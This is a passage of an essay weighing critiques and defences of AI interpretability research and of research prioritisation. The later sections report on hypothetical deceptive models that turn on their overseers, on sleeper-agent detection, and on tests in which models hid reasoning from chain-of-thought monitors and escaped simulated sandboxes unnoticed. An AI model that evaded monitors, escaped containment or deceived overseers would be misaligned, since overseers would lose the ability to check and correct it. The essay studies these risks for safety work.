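Segerie is most confident in his criticism of "enumerative safety", the idea that researchers could list every feature in a model and check the list for dangerous capabilities or intentions. If they find a feature that responds to guns, the model may be dangerous, or it may be good at recognising dangerous objects. In his review, he also distinguishes between knowing what a lie is, being able to lie and actually lying. A label on a feature doesn't show which of these the researchers have found.

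The properties that worry people are also made up of individually harmless features. One such property is situational awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is an AI system undergoing a test. This probably draws on features for the date, the place and what the current user wants. A developer can't remove those features without making the model less useful, and none of them would look alarming on a list. Segerie compares them to atoms, because a chemist can learn little about whether a molecule is poisonous from the atoms in it.

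Checking combinations of features as well as single features soon becomes impractical. A list of 1,000 features contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and large models have far more than 1,000 features. Some dangerous behaviour may also depend on information outside the network. A model that has learned to look up recipes in a book and follow them will follow any recipe in the book, but inspecting the network won't reveal those recipes because they are stored only in the book.

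Segerie had called this strategy doomed from the start, but he withdrew that claim in his review. Sparse autoencoders had surprised him, and he allowed that enumerating features could turn out to be an endgame for the field. He remained unsure how anyone would get from a list of features to a safety argument, because the autoencoders left out many of the model's abilities. Whether the list can be made is therefore an open question, but his point about what it would prove still holds.

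Dmitry Vaintrob accepts much of this but draws a more hopeful conclusion. In *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* (2025), he reads Segerie as claiming that interpretability fails to improve safety noticeably in the vast majority of possible futures. To answer a claim that broad, he needs only a plausible story in which interpretability works, and he doesn't have to show that it is likely.

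Vaintrob's story relies on what physicists call separation of scales. An engineer checking whether a bridge will stand can work with beams, loads and stresses and ignore most of what the crystals in the steel are doing, because they affect the bridge only through a few quantities she already measures. Vaintrob suggests that neural networks may have similar layers, with simple copying circuits at the bottom, grammar or chess positions above them, and the elements of reasoning higher still. Deception would be near the top. If only a handful of high-level processes are active whenever a model produces a word, software could check each word for deception with little computation, without anyone having to understand every neuron.

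This deals with the problem of combinations if researchers can find the right level. But nobody has shown that networks separate so neatly, and Vaintrob doesn't claim that anyone has. He gives each of his stories less than a 50% chance.

### Weather, parking spaces and edge cases

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, object to the bottom-up method itself. They think large networks are complex systems, in which many weak interactions produce patterns that can't be predicted from any single part. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up the activity of neurons. A driver often can't say why she took one parking space and not the one beside it, because too many small influences went into the choice.

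They also argue that any explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave out some of a model's behaviour. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while such an explanation is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is a compression of at least a billion to one. If so short a description captured the model's behaviour, they argue, developers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. The explanation will miss the odd cases that follow no simple rule, which are often where the risks are.

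The argument works well against anyone who wants to summarise a whole model in a paragraph, but few researchers need that. A very long explanation could still be useful if researchers can search it for what they need. Explaining a mechanism also doesn't always mean losing the unusual cases. Understanding the bracket-counting circuit led researchers directly to one, although the model was tiny.

Potts replies more broadly that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up on those. He is right that networks are more accessible, since researchers can record all of a network's activity, run it again and change one part at a time, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. His point that people built them is weaker, because nobody chose the weights.

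Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record, describing the returns from more than a decade of work as roughly nonexistent. In 2021, researchers reported finding a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they tried a different set of texts. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that handled a single task, and a slight change in the task's format made those parts less effective. Shortly before Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote, DeepMind had also given sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing results.

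Some of the failures that critics list are weaker evidence against mechanistic interpretability. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter most to a model's decision. Researchers found that the maps barely changed when layers of the model were replaced with random values, which is strong evidence that the maps are unreliable. But the maps don't describe a network's internal parts, so their failure is only weak evidence against research on circuits.

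Hendrycks and Hiscott propose representation engineering as an alternative. Researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that go with a property such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, so he has a stake in the comparison. Since representation engineering also involves looking inside the model, their argument is more a reason to study larger patterns instead of circuits than a reason to stop studying models' internals.

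Bottom-up tools may sometimes be able to find the larger patterns that Hendrycks and Hiscott want. One reader reported that their team had studied a small language model and found that 13 of 15 features had almost no effect when removed individually. The team then grouped features that tended to become active together, and three of the five groups had between two and seven times the effect of the strongest single feature. This is only one team's account of its own work.

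### A deceiver with nothing planned

Many people give catching deception as their main reason for doing interpretability, but Segerie argues that this is where the field is furthest from success. He cites an eight-level ranking of interpretability tools by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, in which only the top two levels would do much against deception. In 2023, Segerie thought the field had reached the second level and had already found negative results at the fourth.

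He also borrows Hubinger's idea that a model may have no plan to betray its overseers for researchers to detect. Just as a cleaning robot in a factory has no plan for what it would do in a jungle, a model that has never had a chance to seize power need not have a plan for seizing it. It might behave well because it has learned that pleasing whoever is in charge is a good way to gain influence. Researchers who inspected it would correctly find no thoughts of betrayal, but it could still turn on its overseers when an opportunity arrived.

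In his review, Segerie applied this to sleeper agents, models that researchers train to misbehave when a trigger appears. He expected that a sparse autoencoder trained only on text without the trigger would reveal no deception feature, though he hadn't tested this and suggested that somebody should. But he was struck that Anthropic researchers had caught sleeper agents with simple probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. He wondered whether the probes would also work on a model that nobody had trained to be harmful, but he conceded that calling the detection of deception "out of reach" had become a little too strong.

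Hubinger didn't accept the conclusion. In a comment on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, he pointed out that Segerie had quoted his doubts about interpretability but not his view that the alternatives are even harder. This is a serious omission, because a model with no current plan to deceive anyone would pass a behavioural test as easily as an inspection of its internals. The argument therefore counts against relying on any single check, but gives no reason to prefer tests over interpretability.

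Segerie preferred the alternative of building models whose reasoning people can read. Language models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering, and he considered it far easier to monitor those steps than to decode the model's internal activity. He estimated about a 60% chance that models would have to do their dangerous planning in more or less readable text. Hubinger was sceptical because a model needn't write down its deception in a form anyone could recognise.

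By the time of his review, Segerie leaned towards thinking he had been right about this. But the option lasts only while capable models need to write their reasoning down, and he warned that some companies were exploring designs that reason internally instead. If those designs become common, the argument that other methods work better will lose one of its strongest examples.

Vaintrob answers a more extreme version of the worry, which is that a network could hide deceptive behaviour so well that no feasible inspection would find it. He accepts that such networks are possible, as cryptography suggests, but doubts that training produces them. Similarly, no method can prove useful facts about every computer program, but engineers do prove that some important programs meet their specifications, because people don't write programs to be as hard to understand as possible. His reply is a good reason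 to reject the cryptographic argument as proof that detection must fail, but he doesn't estimate how soon detection will succeed.

### Harms, and risks that would remain

Segerie has largely withdrawn his claim that useful interpretability findings would be too dangerous to publish, and now gives it less than a 10% chance of being true. He had worried that companies would use the findings to make models more capable, which is easier than using them for safety because progress in capability is easier to measure. He thinks interpretability hasn't significantly improved capabilities so far, and that it seems better at removing abilities than at adding them.

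Potts supplies some evidence for the worry that Segerie dropped, that interpretability research could speed up AI development. To answer people who say that interpretability never improves anything, Potts lists cases in which it did. Researchers used the discovery of the copying heads to design better alternatives to the standard language-model architecture, and work on a model's internal activity led to improvements in image models. These improvements show that the research is useful, but they are a drawback for anyone worried about the pace of AI development. Neither Potts nor Segerie suggests that they have changed that pace much, so Segerie was probably right to drop the worry.

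Casper's warning about false confidence has held up better, and he puts it at between 70% and 90%. *EIS XIII* gives an example. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had told the UK Parliament that recent advances had resolved the problem of understanding how AI models work, and a letter to President Biden made the same claim. The claim was false, and two people connected with the Biden letter later admitted this.

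Casper thought that Anthropic's promotion of its research had contributed to the misconception. Several readers blamed the investors instead, because Chris Olah and his colleagues at Anthropic had openly described how much work remained. Casper agreed that they had, but still thought that broad statements about interpretable features in large models had encouraged it. The misconception reached governments that were deciding how to regulate AI, so the field's publicity did real harm, whoever was most at fault.

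Segerie is most confident that solving interpretability would leave many dangers in place. Nuclear weapons remain dangerous even though people understand how they work. Someone could still use a fully transparent AI system to do harm on purpose, and competition between companies could still lead to disaster even if each company's systems did exactly what it wanted. He thinks enough cooperation between companies and countries would make humanity safe, but no amount of interpretability would.

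Segerie acknowledges that almost nobody disputes this point. It also applies to nearly all technical work on alignment, so it can't show that interpretability in particular is a poor choice. It mainly explains why he would rather see people move into AI governance than into another kind of technical work.

### What the next researcher would do elsewhere

Even if all of Segerie's surviving claims are correct, they show only that interpretability has limits and has accomplished less than its popularity would suggest. For the streetlight critique to be right, the next person to join the field would also have to do more good elsewhere, and the claims don't establish that.

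A field can be valuable even if an additional researcher would do more good elsewhere. Suppose that 500 people work on interpretability and together have a 10% chance of preventing a catastrophe, while 20 people work on a neglected method with a 2% chance. If the world could keep only one, it should keep interpretability. But if one more researcher would add 0.005 percentage points to interpretability's chance of success and 0.05 to the neglected method's, that person would do ten times as much good on the neglected method. Different numbers could reverse this conclusion, especially if the method is neglected because everyone who tries it gets stuck, as Alice did.

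Several of Segerie's critics come close to agreeing with him about how much effort interpretability deserves. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected strongly to the essay and considers interpretability the best bet for a principled understanding of how neural networks learn. He compared the demand for a theory of impact to asking for the uses of electricity before anyone knew what it was. But Segerie's figures on what junior researchers were choosing led him to think that people were probably giving interpretability too much weight. Vaintrob says that none of his stories make interpretability more important than work on coordination, behavioural testing or the theory of intelligent agents. He concludes that the world needs some fundamental interpretability research, and Segerie had already said that the number of people doing it shouldn't be zero.

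There is more disagreement about the objection that progress is too slow. Vaintrob is most sympathetic to this objection, and thinks it very likely that strange and powerful AI will arrive before researchers have even rough internal methods for tracking deception. But he compares the field to early twentieth-century physics, when researchers had many new ways to probe the atom but did not yet agree on which findings were fundamental. In the published dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a sceptic said that current work seemed very far from useful, but acknowledged that methods can become useful by slowly growing more powerful, and that it is hard to be confident that a new field will fail.

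Segerie's case is weakest on the alternatives to interpretability. His essay recommends technical work for AI governance, tests for dangerous capabilities, demonstrations that alarm people and training models to withstand attack, among other things. Ngo complained that Segerie had listed these without arguing for them, and Segerie agreed that he hadn't made the positive case for governance. Without that case, a reader can accept every criticism of interpretability and still not know what the next researcher should work on.

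In his review, Segerie was pleased with his recommendations because most of those lines of work had advanced a great deal, and he believed they had done more for safety than interpretability had. He may be right, but their growth also makes the old comparison less reliable. Testing for dangerous capabilities was a small field when he recommended it and an important one by the time of his review. The first few people to work on such tests may have done far more good than another interpretability researcher would have, but that doesn't show whether the next person to join the field will.

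## The reply that tractability is a good reason to choose a problem

About a year after Wentworth posted *The Field of AI Alignment*, a LessWrong reviewer replied that much of what he calls streetlighting is "actually correct prioritization by tractability". The reviewer granted that streetlighting is sometimes a real problem. But researchers have limited working years, and a year without progress does no good, however important the problem is.

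Effective altruists usually break this argument into three factors. Importance is how much good solving the problem would do. Tractability here means how much of the problem people would solve by, say, doubling the effort on it. Neglectedness is how few people already work on it, which matters because one more person expands a team of ten proportionally much more than a team of a thousand. The value of an extra researcher is roughly the product of the three.

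Suppose one problem is ten times as important as another, but doubling the effort on it produces only a hundredth as much progress. If equal numbers of people work on both, an extra person does ten times as much good on the less important problem. If the important problem has only a twentieth as many people, an extra person does twice as much good there. The comparison depends on importance, tractability and how many people already work on each problem, so a critic who talks only about importance leaves out two of the three factors, as does a researcher who picks a problem just because it is easy.

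The biologist Peter Medawar made a similar argument in a 1964 review of Arthur Koestler's *The Act of Creation* (*New Statesman*, 19 June, according to Today in Science History). Koestler had complained that scientists don't seem to tackle the big, hard questions, according to LibraryThing's page on *The Art of the Soluble*, which later collected the review. Medawar answered that if politics is the art of the possible, research is the art of the soluble. Nobody admires a scientist for failing at a problem beyond his competence, he wrote, and "Good scientists study the most important problems they think they can solve" (quoted in Taylor, 1991, *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble*).

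According to that last sentence, scientists should choose the most important problem within their reach, even though the slogan sounds like a licence for easy work. By this standard, a researcher who studies a simple circuit when they could make progress on a harder and more important problem has chosen badly.

Medawar accepted that some of the most important problems in biology had therefore not yet reached the agenda of practical research. Biologists could usually wait, because the problems would still be there when methods improved. Many alignment researchers think somebody has to solve their problems before very capable AI arrives. Such a deadline makes a long shot more worthwhile, because nobody can leave the problem to a later generation, but it doesn't make the problem any more soluble.

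### Three hours under the lamp

Researchers, unlike the drunk in the joke, seldom know where their keys are. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 30% chance she dropped her keys under the lamp and a 70% chance she dropped them in the dark. If they are under the lamp, an hour's search there has a 50% chance of finding them, but if they are in the dark, an hour's search there has only a 5% chance.

Her chance of finding the keys in the first hour is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 under the lamp and 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 in the dark. She should start under the lamp, where she is over four times as likely to find them, even though she thinks they are probably somewhere else.

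Each hour that she finds nothing makes it less likely that the keys are under the lamp:

| Fruitless hours under the lamp | Chance the keys are there | Chance of finding them in the next hour under the lamp | Chance of finding them in the next hour in the dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 15.0% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 18% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 5% | 2.5% | 4.7% |

After two hours the choice is nearly a tie, and after three she should move to the dark. If she had initially put the chance that the keys were under the lamp at only 5%, she should have started in the dark, where the first hour would have a 4.75% chance of finding them, compared with 2.5% under the lamp. The break-even point is a one in eleven chance that the keys are under the lamp, because an hour's search is ten times as effective in the light.

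So tractability can justify starting under the lamp even when the keys are probably elsewhere, but it can't justify staying there whatever happens. The same reasoning applies to searching in the dark, so after thirteen fruitless hours there, the searcher should go back and search under the lamp for another hour.

The calculation also works for a group. Suppose ten people can each search for one hour, and each has the same independent chance of success. The best plan is to send three to the lamp and seven into the dark, which gives the group a 47% chance of finding the keys. If all ten search under the lamp, the chance is 30%. Sending everyone there is a poor plan even though the lamp is the best place for the first searcher. Critics of interpretability can therefore agree that the field's first researchers chose well and still object to where the latest recruits are going.

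I made these numbers up, of course, and people who disagree about interpretability would disagree about most of them.

 

The woman looking for her keys knows when an hour has been fruitless. Interpretability researchers have more trouble telling, because they usually find something, such as a new circuit or a better autoencoder, which is like finding coins while looking for keys. Whether they count the work as a failure depends on whether they judge it by what it does for safety or by how it compares with last year's papers. For this reason, some reformers want researchers to decide in advance when they would drop a project.

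The example also leaves out that people searching under the light can see when they have picked up the wrong keys. Adam Shai, an alignment researcher who himself disagrees with much of the mainstream approach, made this point in the debate over Wentworth's post. He thinks it is very easy to fool yourself with philosophically beautiful ideas, and that turning them into an experiment or a model is one of the main ways to find out whether they are any good. If he is right, the searcher in the dark is worse off than the table suggests, because some of the keys she finds will be the wrong ones. A critic in a related discussion replied that nothing guarantees a convenient path to the important problems. That is also true, so good feedback is a reason to prefer one problem to another only if work on either could help with alignment.

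### Easy problems as steps to hard ones

Research on tractable problems can also make less tractable ones easier to study. Leo Gao defended this possibility in his exchange with Wentworth, using the history of natural language processing. For years, many specialists in language and vision held that neural networks matched surface patterns without grasping meaning, so larger networks would bring nobody closer to real intelligence.

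Gao thinks this was reasonable to believe. The networks were shallow in some ways, and even fairly recent ones failed at reasoning that people find easy. The specialists were wrong to conclude that there had been no progress on the hard problem because nobody had solved it. When GPT-2 wrote a news story about unicorns in 2019, it was unclear whether this was a first step towards general reasoning or an amusement that people would soon forget. Gao thinks interpretability is in a similar position and could either work out very well or be a dead end.

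The analogy's weakness is that Gao chose it knowing how GPT-2 had turned out. He estimates that at least 90% of the papers at a leading machine-learning conference contribute nothing to general AI, and many of them must have looked like first steps to somebody. The history of GPT-2 is a good answer to anyone who dismisses easy work just because it leaves out the hard part, but it gives very little reason to think that a particular piece of easy work will turn out the same way.

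Wentworth accepted the general point and suggested testing whether a result would still be relevant once people had solved the rest of the problem, when many other things would have changed unpredictably. Gao compared this to asking whether a method for building AI keeps improving with more computing power. For interpretability, the test is whether today's tools, or tools descended from them, would work on systems built and trained quite differently. Soares doubts that they would still work after a sudden jump in a system's abilities, so he and Gao disagree about whether the tools would carry over rather than whether easy problems are worth solving.

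Two participants in another LessWrong discussion argued over whether anyone can identify the hard part in advance. One compared the critics to climbers planning the hardest stretch before reaching base camp, when the parts that look worst from a distance may turn out to be manageable. This participant expected the most useful research to come from someone who tries something very simple, gets an odd result and investigates it. The other replied that people can know some things about the route from far away, and that if every solution must deal with a certain difficulty, research that ignores it can't be a solution.

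The second argument is sound, but it shows only that research that ignores a difficulty can't be the whole solution. Such research could still supply a tool that the whole solution needs. The critic's better point was about interpretability researchers' promises to get to the harder problems later. Researchers often make these promises, and the critic thought they were typical of streetlighting. Anyone who defends easy work as a step should be able to say what it is a step towards, so that others can check whether the field takes the next step.

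Another reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* found much of the post insightful, but thought that people can do great alignment work without aiming directly at the problem, by following their curiosity, provided that their research taste is good enough. On this view, the field should try to understand AI systems deeply, and solutions may come from directions that nobody planned. This fairly describes how a lot of science has worked, but it is less useful as advice to a funder, who has to distinguish good taste from a liking for easy problems.

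### Building a new lamp

Researchers can also change which problems are tractable. The participant who compared alignment to a climb argued that no subject is under a streetlight until somebody builds one, and that people can build more if they make a specific effort. This participant roughly guessed that between 100 and 1,000 people worked on interpretability as their day job. With so few people, a hard question may have gone unstudied only because nobody had got round to it.

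For example, critics complain that interpretability researchers look for concepts they already recognise, whereas a very capable system may develop concepts that no person has. The critic in the same discussion sketched an experiment for this problem, even though it sounds almost impossible to study. Researchers would see only part of the internal activity of a system that plays gambling games and predicts simple physical events but has no explicit understanding of probability theory. They would try to notice that the system is starting to reason by the rules of probability before it can state those rules.

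The critic, who preferred theoretical work anyway, called this experiment easy mode because the researchers would already understand probability theory. The other participant was interested but thought it too big for a pilot project. Still, the experiment is a good example of a new lamp. It simplifies the original question but keeps the hard part, which is detecting a way of thinking while it is still forming. It also gives the researchers a clear way to fail. Carol's simplification, by contrast, may remove the difficulty she set out to study.

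Building a lamp, or making a question measurable, has its own incentive problem. A researcher may spend a year on it and have nothing to show until the end, when everyone else can use the result. The funders in Wentworth's story would be as likely to drop this researcher as Alice. Making a mediocre question measurable can also do harm by drawing in people who would otherwise have searched more widely.

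### What a decent find does to a search

The economists Johannes Hoelzemann, Gustavo Manso, Abhishek Nagaraj and Matteo Tranchero studied that last danger in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*. They recruited 180 people, mostly students, to play an online gem-hunting game. Players in groups of five saw five mountains, each hiding one gem. Each mountain had a 60% chance of hiding a topaz, the least valuable gem, a 20% chance of hiding a ruby and a 20% chance of hiding a diamond.

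Each round had two turns. On the first turn, the players chose mountains one after another, and then everyone saw what the chosen mountains held. On the second turn, they could return to a known mountain or try a new one. In the basic version, players who chose the same mountain each received the full value of its gem. In some rounds, the experimenters revealed the contents of one mountain before anyone chose.

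The trap arises when a ruby has been revealed. In one version of the game, a topaz was worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11, and an unknown mountain was worth 4 on average. Suppose four players take the ruby and the fifth explores. She gives up 2 on the first turn for a 20% chance of finding a diamond. A diamond would give each player 5 more than the ruby on the second turn, so that chance is worth 1 to each of them on average. She therefore loses 1 on average by exploring, while the group gains 3, so each player would prefer that someone else explore.

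The players behaved much as this calculation suggests. Compared with rounds where they had no information, revealing a ruby cut the share of unknown mountains they explored by 39 percentage points. In rounds that contained a diamond, it cut their chance of finding one by 56 points. Their total earnings fell by about 5%. Revealing a topaz had no detectable effect, so the harm came from revealing a decent find.

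Which of these figures matters for alignment depends on what a partial solution is worth. Earnings fell so little because a ruby is a good prize. The 5% matters more if modest safety research reduces the risk modestly. If research is nearly worthless unless it solves the hard part, as Soares thinks, the relevant figure is the loss of diamonds.

The economists then looked for the same pattern in research on the genetic causes of disease. Early work on Tangier disease, which causes extremely low levels of HDL cholesterol, found a moderate link to one gene in 1982. Researchers concentrated on that gene and didn't identify the real cause, a different gene, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, a disease of the colon, found only weak leads. Researchers searched more widely and found the cause in 1991, although the two diseases had been studied in a similar number of publications.

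Across several thousand diseases, those with a middling lead by 2000 were about 11 percentage points less likely to produce a breakthrough than those with only weak leads, and their breakthroughs came about 1.7 years later. The abstract gives 16 points, which is close to the result for diseases with the fewest researchers. The delay remained among diseases for which researchers eventually found a strong link, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because some diseases with middling leads have no better gene to find.

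They also used the fact that researchers tend to study a human gene earlier if mice have a version of it, because mouse experiments are cheap. Whether a disease gets a middling lead early is therefore partly luck. This method gave a much larger estimate of the effect, 60 points, but the estimate applies only to diseases where the convenience of mice changed what researchers found first.

The genetic data are also some evidence against the stepping-stone argument. Studying a gene with a middling link to one disease seldom led to a breakthrough on a related disease. Such a gene was only slightly more likely than a weakly linked one to prove important for the related disease. Interpretability tools may well transfer better than facts about single genes, but the result is a reason not to assume that work on a moderately promising problem will help solve another.

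If interpretability is like the ruby, with reliable and moderately useful results, then too few people may explore alternatives even if everyone chooses sensibly and nobody flinches as Carol does. But this effect depends on conditions that may not hold in alignment. In the economists' model, it disappears when breakthroughs are too rare. Suppose only 5% of mountains held diamonds and topazes replaced the other diamonds. A lone explorer would give up 3.5 on the first turn to bring the whole group an average gain of 1.25, so the group would do better if everyone took the ruby. Critics who use the study against interpretability therefore have to believe that the hard problems are not close to hopeless.

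Competition also weakens the effect. When only three players could profit from the same mountain, revealing a ruby reduced exploration by 20 points instead of 39, and when only one could, the effect vanished. Interpretability is crowded, which may push ambitious people towards less familiar questions. But the economists cite an estimate that a project beaten to publication still earns about 79% of the citations that a comparable winner gets, so the pressure to go elsewhere may be mild.

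They advise funders to provide "floodlights", broad surveys of a whole area such as the Human Genome Project. The equivalent in alignment might be to fund small, serious attempts at many neglected problems and publish the failures too. That would at least improve estimates of the numbers in the search example.

### Where else the next researcher could go

How much the next researcher could achieve outside interpretability depends on their skills. Wentworth has tried to teach newcomers the necessary skills and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He thinks even a doctorate in machine learning doesn't usually provide comparable skills, and he would rather recruit physicists.

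If Wentworth is right, most interpretability researchers couldn't do much on the problems he considers hard, so work on those problems suffers little when these researchers stay in interpretability. They may still compete with theorists for money and attention. Wentworth's plan partly allows for this, since he would like the physicists to form a community mostly separate from the existing field. His argument is therefore more useful for deciding whom alignment should recruit than for deciding where its current researchers should move.

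The physicists may not find it easy to start either. A doctoral student in physics replied to the post that they seemed to be the kind of person Wentworth wanted and were willing to work for low pay while they learned. But they had no research ideas yet, and their only lead was to apply to MATS, which sounded to them like a way to end up doing streetlight research. Another reader partly blamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for the shortage of theoretical work. When the institute essentially declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach like its own was doomed.

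Segerie agreed with parts of Wentworth's diagnosis but was highly sceptical that recruiting a group of physicists would be productive. One of the organisers of ILIAD, the conference that had impressed Wentworth, was also uncomfortable with the argument. He thought theoretical alignment research was neglected, tractable and important, but he also found sparse autoencoders exciting and considered research on debate vitally important. The tractability reply doesn't necessarily favour interpretability, because someone who can already see how to make progress on a theoretical problem has the same reason to work on it that a good programmer has to work on circuits.

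Segerie's own alternatives are a more serious challenge to interpretability. Many interpretability researchers can already run experiments on language models, which is the skill needed to test for dangerous capabilities and demonstrate alarming behaviour. These alternatives also tend to produce visible results fairly quickly. Moving into governance would take longer, though Alice does it in Wentworth's story. An interpretability researcher can answer Wentworth by saying that the hard problems are intractable, but this doesn't answer Segerie, because much of the work he recommends is tractable too. The choice between interpretability and capability testing has to depend on which matters more and which has fewer people working on it.

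What counts as tractable may also change as AI systems take over more research. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, one reader predicted that AI would advance fastest on problems that have easily checked answers and plenty of training data, such as mathematics and programming. If this holds for safety research, AI systems should be able to run routine circuit experiments well before they can settle arguments about which problems matter. A student who chose interpretability for its quick progress might then add little by running such experiments herself. She could do more by choosing the questions, checking the answers, or using automated experiments to find out whether a problem that nobody could study before has become tractable.

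## The reply that verifying safety needs normal science

The appeal to tractability would justify any research that makes steady progress on something useful, including the capability tests that Segerie recommends. Another reply, more specific to research like interpretability, is that nobody can verify that an AI system is safe without a field whose members use the same methods and catch one another's mistakes. If that is right, the routine experiments that critics see as a symptom of streetlighting are the main reason to value the field.

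The argument's first premise is that a model can pass every behavioural test and still be unsafe. Its second is that a safety claim is worth little unless people outside the company can check the evidence, which they can do only if they agree on how to produce and judge it. Agreed methods and measures are a large part of what Kuhn meant by normal science, so the argument's conclusion is that verifying safety requires a normal science of models' internal workings.

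This reply is narrower than Richard Ngo's defence of interpretability as principled science, which doesn't depend on any particular use. The reply also relies heavily on its first premise, because the other two would support a normal science of behavioural testing just as well.

### Less for a monitor to read

Developers can't see how a model reaches its decisions, so they can't rule out behaviour they never intended. This is the central worry in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He compares looking for deceit in a model's outward behaviour to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

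Developers can also read what a model writes while it reasons. They commonly have one AI model monitor another's actions, written reasoning or both, as the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains. Segerie put much of his hope in the written reasoning, and in March 2026 relying on it still looked fairly safe. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026) reported that models had difficulty controlling what they wrote while reasoning, which makes it harder for them to hide a plan from a monitor.

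The evidence has since become less reassuring. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported on the Institute's pre-release tests of models in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. They found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

One of the tests measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working, which leaves nothing for a monitor of written reasoning to read. The best earlier model could solve problems that take a strong competition student about six minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (ifeng Tech), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

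The Institute also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The Institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. In 96% of runs in another pre-release test, the same model considered whether it was being evaluated.

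Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when the researchers told them to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The Institute has no figure for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

OpenAI researchers now expect the trend to continue, with models becoming harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models that predict text better also reason better without writing anything down. Some kinds of later training can give models more control over what they write. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor.

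These results support the argument's first premise and weaken one of Segerie's best alternatives. They don't show that interpretability can fill the gap, and the Institute says no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning. In May 2026, the Institute had also warned that some features of today's systems may not last, including interpretable internal representations, reasoning in text and a limited ability to game tests.

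Training is one way internal methods could lose their value. If developers keep adjusting a model until a deception detector stops flagging deception, they may get a model that doesn't deceive or one whose deception the detector misses. A reader who raised this problem in a discussion of interpretability hoped that a deeper understanding of models would reduce it, because developers could find and correct the cause.

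### Why an inspector needs a shared test

Amodei wants interpretability to become something like a highly accurate MRI scan. A developer would scan a model for a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to deceive or seek power, then fix any it found and scan the model again. But he thinks governments shouldn't mandate such scans yet, because it isn't clear what a law should require companies to do.

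A government can require crash tests for cars because engineers agree on how fast the car should hit the barrier and what to measure on the dummy. If each AI company could choose how to inspect its model's internals, it could choose an inspection that the model would pass. Casper's complaint that researchers picked the examples for their demonstrations afterwards would then apply to safety certificates too.

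Amodei's figures suggest that the scan is far from ready. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized commercial model, but he thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the medium-sized model's concepts. He would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years of writing, but he also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. By his estimates, the scan could arrive years after the systems for which it is most needed. Anthropic's official goal was more ambitious. It wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems with models by 2027.

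He has an obvious stake in this. The essay opens by saying that nobody can stop AI progress but people can steer it, a convenient belief for the head of an AI company and one that Wentworth's story about Sam would predict. But his argument about what outsiders need to know doesn't depend on his motives, and he also supports chip export controls, partly to give interpretability more time.

At least one philosopher of science has claimed more broadly that alignment as a whole must reach normal science before anyone can solve it. The philosopher compares alignment to alchemy, whose practitioners shared clear aims but were deeply confused about their methods. The philosopher also recognises that a group doesn't acquire a paradigm just by adopting common rules. Alchemy illustrates this, since alchemists could have agreed on a standard test for gold without knowing how to make it.

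So interpretability needs shared measures on which a high score means that researchers have found what the network is doing and that this knowledge helps answer questions about safety.

### How researchers test an explanation

Leo Gao thinks the field can already measure its progress quite well. His essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defends ambitious interpretability, which aims to understand a network fully or nearly fully from the bottom up. He compares ordinary testing to debugging a program by printing a few values, each of which gives a little information and may mislead. A debugger, which lets the programmer pause the program and inspect its state, often reveals several wrong assumptions at once.

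Gao also expects real understanding to be useful for longer. A developer who doesn't know why a fix works can't tell when it will stop working, but knowing the reason gives them a better chance of noticing that a new kind of model will break it.

The ablation test behind the quotation-mark circuit shows what measuring progress involves. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible ways to continue a piece of Python. They gave every part of the model a switch that could freeze that part at its average activity. They trained the switches to freeze as many parts as possible while keeping the model's error on the task at a set level, and the parts left working were the circuit. That level usually meant giving the correct continuation a probability of about 86%.

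Researchers often turn the result of such a test into a faithfulness score. Suppose the whole model answers correctly 98% of the time, guessing would get 50%, and the model gets 92% when everything outside the circuit is frozen. The circuit recovers 42 of the 48 percentage points between guessing and the whole model, so its faithfulness is 87.5%.

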